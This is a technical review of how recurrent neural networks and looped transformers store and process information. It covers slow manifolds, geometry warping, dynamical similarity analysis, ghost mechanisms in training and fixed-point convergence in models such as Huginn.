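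The ideal memory for a continuous quantity such as an angle is a continuous attractor, a line or ring of fixed points, one for each value. Tiny changes to the weights destroy it. According to *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), a slow manifold is close to a continuous attractor if activity corresponds smoothly and almost one-to-one to the remembered value, the value drifts at a bounded speed, and the memory withstands noise in the state and the update rule. Under these conditions, a small smooth change to the dynamics would turn the slow manifold into a continuous attractor.

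In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained networks to track an angle from its velocity. Standard gated networks (GRUs and LSTMs) mostly broke the ring into separate stable points with unstable points between them. A network in which a second population of units divides the activity of the first kept a smoother ring. In a task with a blank delay, which the GRUs and LSTMs didn't learn successfully, that network approximated a continuous attractor.

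*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that the learning rate, or even adding a period to the task after the response, can determine whether a network learns to use a slow manifold or a cycle. Methods that compare update rules are suited to testing whether two networks have the same mechanism.

### Warping over time

Rotating the representations of remembered inputs changes the activity that encodes them but preserves their geometry. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) claim in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* that recurrent networks compute by changing the geometry too, stretching some differences between inputs and compressing others.

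Let $\kappa$ be a task variable, such as the strength of an input, and let $a_t=\partial h_t/\partial\kappa$ be the change in hidden state per small change in $\kappa$. The metric is its squared length:

$$G_t=\|a_t\|^2$$

With several task variables, the metric is a table of the dot products between their vectors $a_t$. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change these dot products. The table is a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring small distances on a curved surface, and it varies over time.

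Applying the chain rule to the update $h_{t+1}=F(h_t,u_t)$ shows how to follow it from step to step:

$$a_{t+1}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,a_t+\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,\frac{du_t}{d\kappa},\qquad a_0=0$$

The first term carries the existing sensitivity forward, and the second adds the effect of the current input. Pellegrino and Chadwick use the continuous-time version.

Suppose two constant inputs each feed a separate unit. The first unit keeps its whole state at each step and the second keeps half. After one step, both inputs have a metric of 1. After ten steps, the first has a metric of $10^2=100$ and the second has nearly $2^2=4$. The network has compressed the second input relative to the first by a factor of about 25, only because the second unit leaks.

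Pellegrino and Chadwick's first recurrent task had two noisy inputs and a context cue that determined which input's sign the network should report. Early in a trial, the metric was about equal for the two inputs. By the time the network reported its answer, the metric's entry for the irrelevant input had fallen considerably, and the network had stretched its representation of the relevant input around zero, where the correct answer changes.

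In the second task, a network had to remember two angles and report them in order after a variable delay. The states for all pairs of angles formed a torus. Its geometry took shape while the inputs arrived, stayed stable over the delay, and changed during recall. The first angle contributed more to the metric while the network reported it, and then the second did. The readout also aligned with whichever angle the network had to report.

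### Computation or side effect

Pellegrino and Chadwick tested whether warping matters by adding a loss term that controlled the ratio between the two inputs' metric entries during training on the context task.

| Training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.968 |
| Ordinary | 0.001 |
| Ordinary, with the ratio pushed to 1 | 0.239 |
| Recurrent weights left untrained | 0.234 |
| Recurrent weights trained only to warp, then the rest on the task | 0.001 |

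They conclude that warping is necessary and sufficient for the task. The result in the last row is striking, but the warping loss did contain task information, contrary to their claim. It specified which input to compress in each context, and selecting the right input is most of the task.

The evidence that compression is necessary is weaker. The correct outputs are 1 and −1, so a network that always gave the right sign at half the right size would have an error of 0.25. The constrained networks may therefore have been choosing correctly much of the time. The constraint also penalized any extra stretching of the relevant input, which a sharp switch between −1 and 1 needs. A network can also ignore an input without compressing it. For example, if the hidden state is $(u_1,u_2)$ in one context and $(u_2,u_1)$ in the other, a readout of the first coordinate always gives the relevant input, and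 both inputs keep a metric of 1.

The metric shows how much the hidden state depends on a variable, but not how much the answer does. Let $y$ be the network's final output and $q_t=\partial y/\partial h_t$ the effect on it of a small nudge to the hidden state at time $t$. Once the input that carries $\kappa$ has ended,

$$\frac{dy}{d\kappa}=q_t\cdot a_t$$

at every later time step up to the response. The left side doesn't depend on $t$, so the product stays constant even if $a_t$ grows or shrinks. If a memory shrinks to a tenth of its size and the network later amplifies it tenfold, $G_t$ falls to a hundredth and recovers, and the answer is the same as if nothing had happened. The second angle in the memory task is a similar case, since the network can still report it after giving it a smaller share of the metric.

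Such detours work less well under noise. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, prove for linear networks that total activity multiplied by sensitivity to noise is at least the square of the delay. If a network halves its activity, the lower limit on its noise sensitivity doubles. The noise here enters the units throughout the trial, unlike the noisy stimuli that slow manifolds tolerated. They also show that pressure for small weights leads to one slow, persistent direction of activity, while pressure for low activity leads to a chain of directions that passes the memory along and amplifies it just before the response.

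In the low-activity networks, the directions with the most variance differed from those with the most influence on the output. A large change in the metric can therefore come from activity that hardly affects the answer, and a small change can come from activity that affects it strongly. For the context task, a direct test would restore the irrelevant input to full strength only along directions orthogonal to $q_t$. If the answers stayed correct, the compression of that input was a side effect.

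## Comparing the dynamics of recurrent networks as they learn

Two recurrent networks can pass through identical hidden states while following different update rules. Suppose an adding network follows $h_{t+1}=h_t+u_t$ and receives an input of 1 at every step, while a leaky network follows $h_{t+1}=0.5h_t+u_t$ and receives inputs of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Starting from 0, both go through 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they are identical on every measure of geometry. But if noise shifts the hidden state, the resulting error persists in the adding network and halves at every step in the leaky one.

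The same rule can also produce different shapes. Let one hidden state move around a circle by 10 degrees per step, and let another do the same on a circle stretched threefold along one axis. Linear CKA between them is only 0.78, yet relabeling each point of the circle as the matching point of the ellipse turns one rule into the other. Mathematicians call such rules conjugate. Rules $F$ and $G$ are conjugate if there is a continuous, invertible map $\varphi$ with a continuous inverse such that, for every state $h$,

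$$\varphi(F(h))=G(\varphi(h))$$

Taking a step and then relabeling gives the same state as relabeling and then taking a step.

### Fixed points across thousands of networks

Relabeling carries fixed points to fixed points, so their arrangement is one thing to compare. To find a fixed point, researchers hold the input constant and adjust $h$ until the update rule changes it as little as possible. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the dynamics are approximately linear:

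$$h_{t+1}\approx h^*+J(h_t-h^*)$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the update rule. Each step multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector of $J$ by its eigenvalue, so the deviation dies out if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grows if it is larger. At a stable fixed point all small deviations die out. At a saddle some of them grow.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks differed in architecture (LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler designs), activation function, size, weight penalty and random seed. In the flip-flop task, a network has to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. The typical solution has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, at the corners of a rough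 cube. Saddles between them direct the state to the correct corner.

To compare these arrangements, they started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where it ended up. The resulting tables of probabilities were very similar across architectures, whereas SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. In another task, networks had to add up one noisy input and ignore a second. On this task, SVCCA rated trained networks with ReLU activation functions as more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained networks with tanh activation functions.

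The fixed points did not match completely across networks. The comparison requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded the flip-flop networks with an unusual number, which were fewer than 10 percent of the flip-flop networks. In the adding task, every architecture approximated a line of fixed points, but the arrangement of those points differed by activation function. The gated networks also spread the running sum over many directions, while plain networks used one.

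### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to the update rule. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a four-step method for comparing dynamics using only recorded activity.

1. Join the activity $x_t$ with delayed copies of it, $x_{t-\tau},\dots,x_{t-p\tau}$, into one long vector.
2. Keep the $r$ directions in which these vectors vary most, and scale each direction to the same variance. Call the result $v_t$.
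3. Find the matrix $A$ that best predicts each step from the one before, $v_{t+1}\approx Av_t$.
4. Do the same for the other network, which gives a matrix $B$, and find the smallest distance between the two under rotation or reflection:

$$d(A,B)=\min_{C^\top C=I}\|A-CBC^\top\|_F$$

$C$ appears twice because rotating the coordinates changes both the state that a map takes in and the state that it produces.

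The delayed copies supply information that a single measurement lacks. If someone records only the horizontal position on the circle, $x_t=\cos(10°t)$, the current value doesn't show whether the next one will be higher or lower. Two successive values determine the next one, because $x_{t+1}=1.97x_t-x_{t-1}$. For nonlinear networks, the linear map is an approximation. In theory, any dynamics become linear in a space of infinitely many functions of the state, and the delayed copies are a finite substitute for that space.

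Rotations of 10 and 20 degrees per step can visit the same circle, but no change of coordinates turns one into the other. Rotating the coordinates leaves both maps as they are, and a reflection only reverses the direction of one, which makes the match worse. The DSA distance is therefore

$$\|R_{10}-R_{20}\|_F=2\sqrt2\,\sin5°\approx0.25$$

on a scale where two rotations of the plane can be at most 2.83 apart. Linear CKA, if it pairs the two by time step over 36 steps, is exactly 0, the score of unrelated signals, although the networks differ only in speed.

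The rescaling in step 2 reduces the distance between the ellipse and the circle from 0.37 to 0. Without it, the ellipse would be further from the circle than the same circle at twice the speed is.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 flip-flop networks. A classifier could use Procrustes distances to tell the architectures apart, but did little better than chance with DSA distances, as expected if the networks all share the same fixed points. They also tested three noisy decision networks with different dynamics: one with two stable states, one with a line of fixed points and one that leaks back to a single fixed point. They chose the inputs so that all three had the same average trajectories. DSA still separated them almost perfectly by using the noise in single trials, which shows how each network responds to small disturbances.

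Networks trained on the flip-flop task reach a shared solution, but this isn't true of every task. In *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic*, 90 networks learned to report whether three numbers add up to a multiple of 3, and a map of their DSA distances showed a wide variety of solutions. One network stored the running sum in the timing of an oscillation. Others used stable fixed points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line. Two networks that solve the same task can therefore have different dynamics even when both are well trained.

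DSA is slow: a single comparison took Ostrow and colleagues at least 30 seconds on a graphics processor. At that speed, comparing all 28,680 pairs of 240 networks would take about ten days. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, November 2025) presents a faster version. It sets the number of directions $r$ automatically, by discarding those too weak to distinguish from noise. It also offers three quicker ways to search for $C$, since the original method spends much of its time restoring $C$ to an exact rotation after every update. The faster version minimizes the same distance, so any weakness in how that distance is defined remains.

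### Compound tasks built from subtasks

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested whether DSA can detect dynamics that a network learns piece by piece. In their compound task, a network compares two noisy stimuli and, after a delay, chooses the weaker one. The subtasks were choosing the stronger stimulus, choosing the weaker one, and choosing the stronger one after a delay. Laura Driscoll and coworkers had found that recurrent networks solve this kind of task by combining the dynamics of its subtasks.

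The reference networks learned the compound task from scratch, with all weights free to change. Other networks first trained on some or all of the subtasks. Most of these then learned the compound task with every weight frozen except the input weights, so they had to rely on their existing recurrent dynamics. Guilhot and colleagues predicted that untrained networks would be furthest from the reference, partially pretrained ones closer, and fully pretrained ones closest, frozen or not. They made no prediction for networks without pretraining in which only the input weights could change.

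Before testing this, they compared DSA, CKA and Procrustes on simulated trajectories from the Lorenz system, a standard example of nonlinear dynamics. In one test, two copies of a trajectory differed only in their added noise. With a good measure, the dissimilarity between them should hardly change as the noise shrinks. It changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA. In another test, a second trajectory gradually faded out of a mixture, which should make the dissimilarity fall in a straight line. A linear fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA.

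Guilhot and colleagues call this a very slight advantage, but even that may overstate it, because they had tuned DSA's delay settings on the same kind of test, while CKA and Procrustes had no settings to tune. The chosen values, 33 delays at intervals of 6 steps, span nearly all of a trial's 200 steps, leaving only a few transitions per trial for fitting the map. They report that other settings changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

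The measures differed much more on trained networks. Guilhot and colleagues compared each of the 72 networks in every group with the reference network that had the same hyperparameters. The table gives p-values comparing each group's distances from the reference networks with those of the fully pretrained, frozen group.

| Group | Weights trained on the compound task | DSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
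| Untrained | none | $2.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| No pretraining | input only | 0.0003 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Some subtasks | input only | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| All subtasks | all | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Only DSA gave the predicted order. CKA and Procrustes could not distinguish untrained networks from fully pretrained ones. The difference between partial and full pretraining is the least certain part of the DSA result. When Guilhot and colleagues split the networks by architecture, this difference was barely significant in gated networks (p = 0.046) and not significant in plain ones (p = 0.22), though each group had fewer networks.

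CKA and Procrustes did detect some effects of training. When Guilhot and colleagues compared every group with every other, all three measures showed greater similarity between networks that had trained on more of the same tasks. The share of tasks they had in common explained 52 percent of the variation in DSA, 40 percent in Procrustes and 30 percent in CKA. Even DSA distinguished only between no overlap, partial overlap and full overlap.

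As the reference networks learned the compound task, their DSA distance to the fully pretrained networks shrank and their distance to those without pretraining grew. Across six stages of training, pairs with a larger gap in accuracy also tended to have a larger DSA distance, but the gap explained only about 12 percent of the variation. This is modest evidence that DSA tracks what the networks compute. The very small p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same networks appear in many of the 3,456 pairs.

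Among small Mamba models, by contrast, untrained ones were about as close to the reference by DSA as fully pretrained ones (p = 0.75). Only the models whose training was limited to their input weights differed noticeably. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba's hidden dynamics are rich enough from the start that learning happens mostly in the layers that read them out. By CKA and Procrustes, however, the untrained and pretrained models differed greatly (p < $10^{-25}$). The geometry may have changed while the dynamics stayed the same, or DSA may have failed to detect a real change in the dynamics. Training only the readout of an otherwise random Mamba model would directly test whether the initial dynamics are rich enough.

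### Inputs and relabelings

Guilhot and colleagues compared hidden states only while the stimulus was arriving, and the frozen networks could adapt only by changing how the stimulus enters. Some of the measured differences may therefore come from the input rather than the recurrent dynamics. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA doesn't account for the effect of inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes their extension, which separates a system's own dynamics from those its input drives and compares each.

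DSA also has trouble with curved relabelings, because rescaling and rotation undo only linear ones. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) took a rule that pulls a single number towards 1/2 and relabeled the numbers with increasingly wavy functions. Each relabeled rule was conjugate to the original, but the DSA distance, divided by $\sqrt r$, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their own measure, which searches over relabelings of the states, never exceeded about 0.08. However, they had given it a family of functions that contained the right one, which nobody could do for an ordinary trained network. They also prove that two systems can look the same under the kind of match DSA uses without being conjugate.

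How much this matters probably depends on the system. When Ostrow and colleagues deformed a ring of stable states with a curved function, the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, on an angular scale from 0 to 3.14. It reached almost 1.57 when they turned a line of stable states into a closed ring.

Conjugacy can also be too loose a standard. A memory that keeps half of its value at each step is conjugate to one that keeps 80 percent, because relabeling every positive $x$ as $x^{0.32}$ turns the first rule into the second. After ten steps, the first memory retains 0.1 percent of its value and the second retains 11 percent. That difference is worth measuring in a working-memory task, and DSA detects it.

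### Bifurcations and ghosts

A small update to the weights usually moves a recurrent network's fixed points only slightly, but at a bifurcation it changes the dynamics qualitatively, for example by creating or destroying a fixed point. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for one class of ReLU networks, certain bifurcations make the gradient of the loss approach infinity or zero. Such bifurcations could therefore cause the sudden jumps in loss that are common in recurrent networks.

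But the loss can also drop suddenly without a bifurcation. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, show this with a model that has one state variable $\kappa$ and one trainable parameter $r$. The state changes at the rate

$$\dot\kappa=\kappa^2+r$$

If $r$ is negative, there are fixed points at $\pm\sqrt{-r}$. They merge when $r$ reaches 0 and vanish when it becomes positive. This change is a bifurcation. For small positive $r$, the state still lingers near 0, where its speed is $r$. This slow spot, a remnant of the lost fixed points, is called a ghost. A state that starts at 0 takes $\pi/(2\sqrt r)$ to escape.

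The model has to output 0 until time $T$ and then 1 until $2T$, and its output switches when the state escapes. The best value is therefore $r^*=\pi^2/(4T^2)$, and the loss is the error in timing:

$$L(r)=\left|T-\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}\right|\quad\text{for } r\ge r^*/4$$

Suppose training starts at $r=10r^*$, where the state escapes much too early and the loss is $0.68T$. The gradient is proportional to $r^{-3/2}$, so it is small at first and grows as $r$ falls. With a small learning rate, the loss falls only to $0.5T$ in the first 90 percent of training, then to 0 in the last 10 percent. The loss curve has a long plateau and a sudden drop, but $r$ stays positive throughout, so no fixed point appears or disappears.

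The steep gradient near $r^*$ can also stop learning. If an update pushes $r$ below $r^*/4$, the output never switches on during the trial, so the loss is constant and the gradient is zero. With the loss averaged over time, the learning rate at which this starts to happen is proportional to $T^{-4}$, so doubling the delay makes it 16 times lower.

Dinc and colleagues found the same behavior in networks of 100 units whose recurrent weight matrix has rank one. A single number describes the recurrent state of such a network, so its fixed points are easy to count. In their example, the loss dropped abruptly as a ghost formed, and the network had exactly one fixed point throughout training. At a higher learning rate, a bifurcation occurred and ended learning.

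Both kinds of change can occur in one training run. A rank-two network was trained to report, after a delay, which of two cues it had received. Its loss dropped sharply twice. At the first drop, a bifurcation created two stable states, one for each answer, but the network responded too early. At the second, two ghosts formed and delayed the response. Networks without a limit on rank also developed ghosts, although Dinc and colleagues examined only a few representative cases in detail.

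### Reorganization without bifurcations

*Ghost mechanism* shows that sudden learning doesn't require a bifurcation, but it doesn't show how often networks learn without one. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) trained 100 rank-one networks to add two numbers presented at different times. Of the 97 that succeeded, roughly a fifth had a single fixed point during and after the jump in accuracy, so they learned without a bifurcation. In the others, the number of fixed points often changed, and on average it rose sharply at the time of the jump.

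The width of the one-dimensional slow manifold, the region in which the state hardly moves, rose with accuracy (average rank correlation 0.87), while the number of fixed points showed no clear trend.

In networks without a limit on rank, Haputhanthri and colleagues searched numerically for the slowest states. This method can't fully distinguish fixed points from ghosts and other slow points, so a change in the points it finds doesn't necessarily mean that a bifurcation occurred. The 2019 comparison of thousands of networks has the same ambiguity because it counted very slow points as fixed points.

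The slow points could also reorganize long before performance improved. In one run, a second branch of slow points appeared at epoch 800, with only a brief spike in the loss. Accuracy did not jump until about epoch 2,500, when the slow points had spread out into something like a plane. Someone watching only the loss curve would probably have dismissed the spike as noise.

To test whether slow dynamics help a network learn, Haputhanthri and colleagues added a penalty on changes in half of the units from one time step to the next. On the addition task, a stronger penalty shortened the plateau. They also tried the penalty on a task that required counting pulses on two channels, using networks with strong initial connections, which are hard to train. The penalty raised the number of networks that learned this task from 0 of 20 to 14 of 20. Weight decay also got more of these networks past the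 plateau, but often by shrinking the recurrent weights, which the penalty changed less.

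## Language models that apply the same layers repeatedly

A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped transformer, applies the same few layers many times before it predicts a token. Each pass adds depth, as another layer would, but it reuses the same weights, so it is also a time step of a recurrent network. Comparing the states after passes 5 and 6 therefore compares both two layers and two time steps.

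Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the main example, a model with 3.5 billion parameters called Huginn. Two opening layers $P$ turn the tokens $x$ into vectors $e$. A shared block $R$ of four layers then updates a state $s$, which starts as random noise, and two closing layers $C$ turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

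$$e=P(x),\qquad s_i=R(e,s_{i-1}),\qquad p=C(s_r)$$

With $r=32$ passes, a token goes through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32. The number of passes greatly affects performance on some tasks. Huginn solved no grade-school math problems with one pass and 35 to 42 percent with 32, depending on how strictly the scoring treated the answer's format.

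The block receives the same vectors $e$ at every pass, which is known as input injection. Because this input is constant, unlike the words fed to an LSTM, the state changes only through the network's own dynamics and can reach a fixed point.

A stable state can also mean that repeating the block has no effect. In one failed training run, the block's output came to depend only on $e$ and not on the incoming state, so further passes could not change it. The model predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one.

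### Measuring change from pass to pass

Let $\Delta_i=s_i-s_{i-1}$ be the update at pass $i$. Its relative size is $\|\Delta_i\|/\|s_{i-1}\|$, and the cosine between $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_{i-1}$ measures how much the update's direction has changed since the previous pass. CKA compares the arrangement of many tokens' states after one pass with their arrangement after another. In a disturbance test, researchers add a little noise to the state, continue the run with and without the noise, and measure the ratio of the gap between the two runs after each pass to the gap before it. A ratio below 1 means that the disturbance shrinks.

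Here is what three of these measures give for some simple motions in a plane.

| Motion | Length of update | Cosine between successive updates | Disturbance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling: the distance to a fixed point halves at each pass | halves | 1 | 0.5 |
| Circling by 30° per pass | constant | 0.87 | 1 |
| Sliding by the same amount per pass | constant | 1 | 1 |
| Spiraling inwards: 30° per pass, radius falls by 10% | falls by 10% | 0.87 | 0.9 |

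CKA can miss both circling and sliding, since it ignores any rotation or shift that all tokens share.

The relative size of the update can miss sliding too. A state that starts at zero and moves one unit per pass in the same direction is 50 units long after 50 passes, so the next update is only 2 percent of its length, although its speed has not changed. Huginn rescales its state after every pass, which prevents this growth.

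### Fixed points, orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 passes, took the last state as an approximate end point and measured each token's distance from it at every earlier pass. They also plotted the paths of selected tokens along the six main directions of activity. Many tokens settled at a fixed point. Others circled, such as the "3" in a math problem about a 3 egg omelette, and a few slid steadily in one direction, such as the word "wrong" in one prompt. The same token followed a similar path from different random starting states. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model could use the steady sliding to count its passes, but this is a guess based on the shape of the path.

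Orbits and sliders seem to be rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point. They compared four looped models on 256 math problems, again using the state after 128 passes as the end point. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance to the end point must be zero at pass 128, so the evidence that the first three models settled is that their distance was already close to zero long before then.

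Input injection probably explains much of the difference, since Ouro doesn't have it. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models and found that none settled without injection. With it, most did, except those that used Ouro's way of normalizing activity. For models that don't normalize the state, one can write the update as

$$s_{i+1}=As_i+Be+\text{nonlinear terms}$$

Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix, so the linear part passes on every deviation unchanged. With the usual random starting weights for injection, the eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitudes below 1, and deviations tend to shrink toward zero. In the converted Llama, the largest eigenvalue magnitude after training was 0.48.

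Blayney and colleagues then trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$ replaced $A$. With $\rho=0.25$, predictions stayed good far beyond 16 passes, the maximum in training. With $\rho=1$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse outside the trained range. This experiment is stronger evidence that stability matters than a comparison between finished models, which differ in many other ways.

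### Cycles inside the block

Even after a model settles, its activity keeps changing from layer to layer. Suppose a block has two layers, one that adds 2 to a number and one that halves it. Each pass takes a state of 2 to 4 and then back to 2. Recording the state once per pass shows a fixed point, while recording it after every layer shows it alternating between 2 and 4.

Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever the whole block reaches a fixed point, the state after each of its layers does too, and these fixed points can differ from layer to layer. The three models that settled did cycle through such fixed points, and each layer's attention pattern also became nearly constant across passes. Huginn's orbits are a different phenomenon, because they appear even when the state is recorded once per pass.

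The contents of the cycle depend on the model. In Ouro and Parcae, each pass repeats roughly the sequence of attention patterns that a comparable ordinary transformer goes through once, from first layer to last. The converted Llama repeats only the middle part of that sequence. Huginn's patterns didn't resemble those of any ordinary model in the comparison.

### Tokens settle at different passes

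Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured when each token settles, using a much smaller model of Huginn's design that averaged eight passes in training. After every pass, Logan compared the new prediction with the previous one by their KL divergence:

$$\sum_v p_i(v)\ln\frac{p_i(v)}{p_{i-1}(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the two predictions are identical. The average fell from 0.39 at pass 2 to 0.0000085 at pass 16, and the updates to the state also shrank.

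A token counted as still moving if its divergence was above 0.001. By that measure, the typical token had settled by about pass 6. The share still moving was 33 percent at pass 7, about 10 percent at pass 8 and 0.1 percent at pass 16. Whitespace settled first and content words last. The loss stopped improving at about pass 8 and stayed flat up to pass 32.

Logan suggests that the useful number of passes follows the average used in training, since a smaller model trained with an average of four passes stopped improving after four. Huginn fits this only loosely, and the amount of context also seems to matter. On a set of difficult science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes without worked examples in the prompt, but only after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

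### A jump between the first and second pass

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) uses CKA to compare the states inside a different looped model, which has one opening layer, a block of five layers applied six times, and five closing layers. The state after the first pass through the block was almost identical to the output of the opening layer (CKA of 0.996). Both were much less similar to the states after all later passes (about 0.33 to 0.65), while the states after passes 2 to 6 were very similar to one another (at least 0.907). Hegazy and colleagues call the change between the first and second passes a representational phase transition.

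However, the CKA map is a poor guide to how much each pass changes the state or lowers the loss. The first pass barely affected CKA similarity, but it made the largest change to the state, 32 percent of its length. It also cut the loss from 5.29 to 3.77, more than half of the total improvement from all six passes. The second pass changed the state less and lowered the loss by less, to 3.14, yet the similarity collapsed at that pass. A few directions or tokens with very large activations might dominate the score, as they do in the blocks that CKA finds in ordinary networks. The first pass could have left those unchanged while changing much of the rest of the state.

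### Disturbances that shrink or grow

In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) ran the disturbance test on Huginn, three versions of their own looped model Sona, and two ordinary transformers. Partway through the network, they added noise to the state that was a tenth of the state's length.

| Model | Change in disturbance per pass or layer |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.892 |
| Sona, three versions | 1.053 to 1.069 |
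| Qwen3-1.7B (ordinary) | 1.060 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (ordinary) | 1.011 |

In Huginn, a disturbance halves about every six passes. This agrees with the other evidence that most of its tokens settle.

Growth is harder to interpret in the ordinary transformers because the test compares the disturbance with its original size, not with the size of the state. In a residual stream whose norm grows as much as Gemma 2 27B's, a disturbance that grew fivefold would have become smaller relative to the state. The figure for Qwen3 is also uncertain. A ratio of 1.060 per layer gives roughly fivefold growth over 28 layers, but Dau and colleagues also report growth of more than 80-fold, which would need a ratio of about 1.17.

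Dau and colleagues could not establish why Huginn differs. Varying the number of passes during training isn't enough to explain it. They trained one copy of Sona for 1,000 further steps with a varying number of passes and another with a fixed number, and the ratios were 1.053 and 1.069 respectively. They name model size, amount of training data and block design as possible causes. The input injection experiments make block design a good candidate.

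The state could still be circling even if the ratio is below 1. Huginn's state has 5,280 dimensions per token, and random noise spreads over all of them. If the state circled in a plane without fading, that plane would receive less than a thousandth of the noise's variance, so the test would barely detect the circling at first.

### Whether circling does useful work

Circling could be part of the computation or a slowly fading motion that continues after the answer is settled. Geiping and colleagues lean towards the first view. They note that orbits often occur on numbers in math problems and on words that shape the response, such as "makes" and "thinks", and they compare the orbits with the circles in networks that learn modular addition. The comparison is loose, because those circles arrange different numbers, whereas in Huginn a single token moves around a circle.

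*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's states into words during the loop to look for intermediate results in its arithmetic. It found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning across passes. The states could still contain intermediate results in a form that this decoding misses.

The best test so far comes from Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*. They studied two small looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, called FPRM and HRM. Near a fixed point, they split the remaining deviation into a slowly fading oscillation $u$ and everything else, $e$ (not the input vectors this time):

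$$u_{t+1}=Su_t,\qquad e_{t+1}=Ae_t+Bu_t$$

At each pass, $S$ turns or flips the oscillation and multiplies its size by $r$. $B$ passes the oscillation on to the rest of the state, so the rest can't settle faster than the oscillation does. If $A$ alone halved $e$ at every pass, a hundredfold reduction would take seven passes. With the two coupled and $r$ at 0.98, it takes about 230 passes once the slow motion dominates.

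To check this, Park and Rusch took states close to the solution, multiplied $u$ once by 1, 0.5 or 0 while leaving $e$ unchanged, and then let the original network continue. Removing the oscillation made the state settle sooner, by about as much as the equations predicted, and the answer stayed the same. The prediction held both for FPRM, whose state flips from side to side, and for HRM, whose state spirals.

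But FPRM did worse on the task when its flipping motion was repeatedly suppressed before its answer had settled. So both views may be right at different times, since the motion may contribute to the answer early on and only delay convergence later.

The evidence for the delay is strong, because the equations predicted its size in advance. It is less surprising that the answer stayed the same, since these states were already near a stable solution. The evidence that the oscillation is useful early on is weaker, because suppressing any large part of the activity could push a network into states where it works poorly, even if the oscillation carried no information. It is also unknown whether any of this applies to Huginn's orbits. One could test this by removing the plane of an orbit at different passes and checking when the answer changes.

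### When a small update is misleading

Stopping rules save computation by ending the loop once a pass changes little. Geiping and colleagues stop when the KL divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005, which lowered Huginn's score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56. Logan applied a similar rule to each token and matched the quality of eight passes with an average of 4.94. A linear classifier trained to predict when a token had settled needed 7.99 passes. Logan's test program still ran all the passes, so it saved no time, and the best possible speedup was about 1.5-fold.

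Rules based on the state don't require computing a prediction after every pass, but a small update doesn't prove that the computation has stopped, because small updates can add up. In Huginn, Dau and colleagues found that the relative update fell from 0.92 to below 0.03 after pass 16, and then only to 0.019 by pass 32. Over those last 16 passes, it shrank by at most about 3 percent per pass. If it kept shrinking at that rate and the remaining updates all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to about 60 percent of the state's length. The loss changed by less than 0.002 nats between passes 16 and 32, so the updates in those passes were probably of little use for ordinary text, but one can't infer that from their size alone.

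Updates can also shrink because a gate limits them. In the model that Hegazy and colleagues built, a gate mixes the old state with the block's output. Over six passes, the block's output stayed about the same length, but the gated update fell from 17.6 to 6.5. The state had still not reached a fixed point, since it was changing by 11 percent at the last pass, and running the model for 12 passes instead of 6 raised the loss from 2.68 to 2.74. A state can even slow down almost completely and then speed up again, as happens in small recurrent networks near a ghost, which is the remnant of a fixed point that has disappeared.

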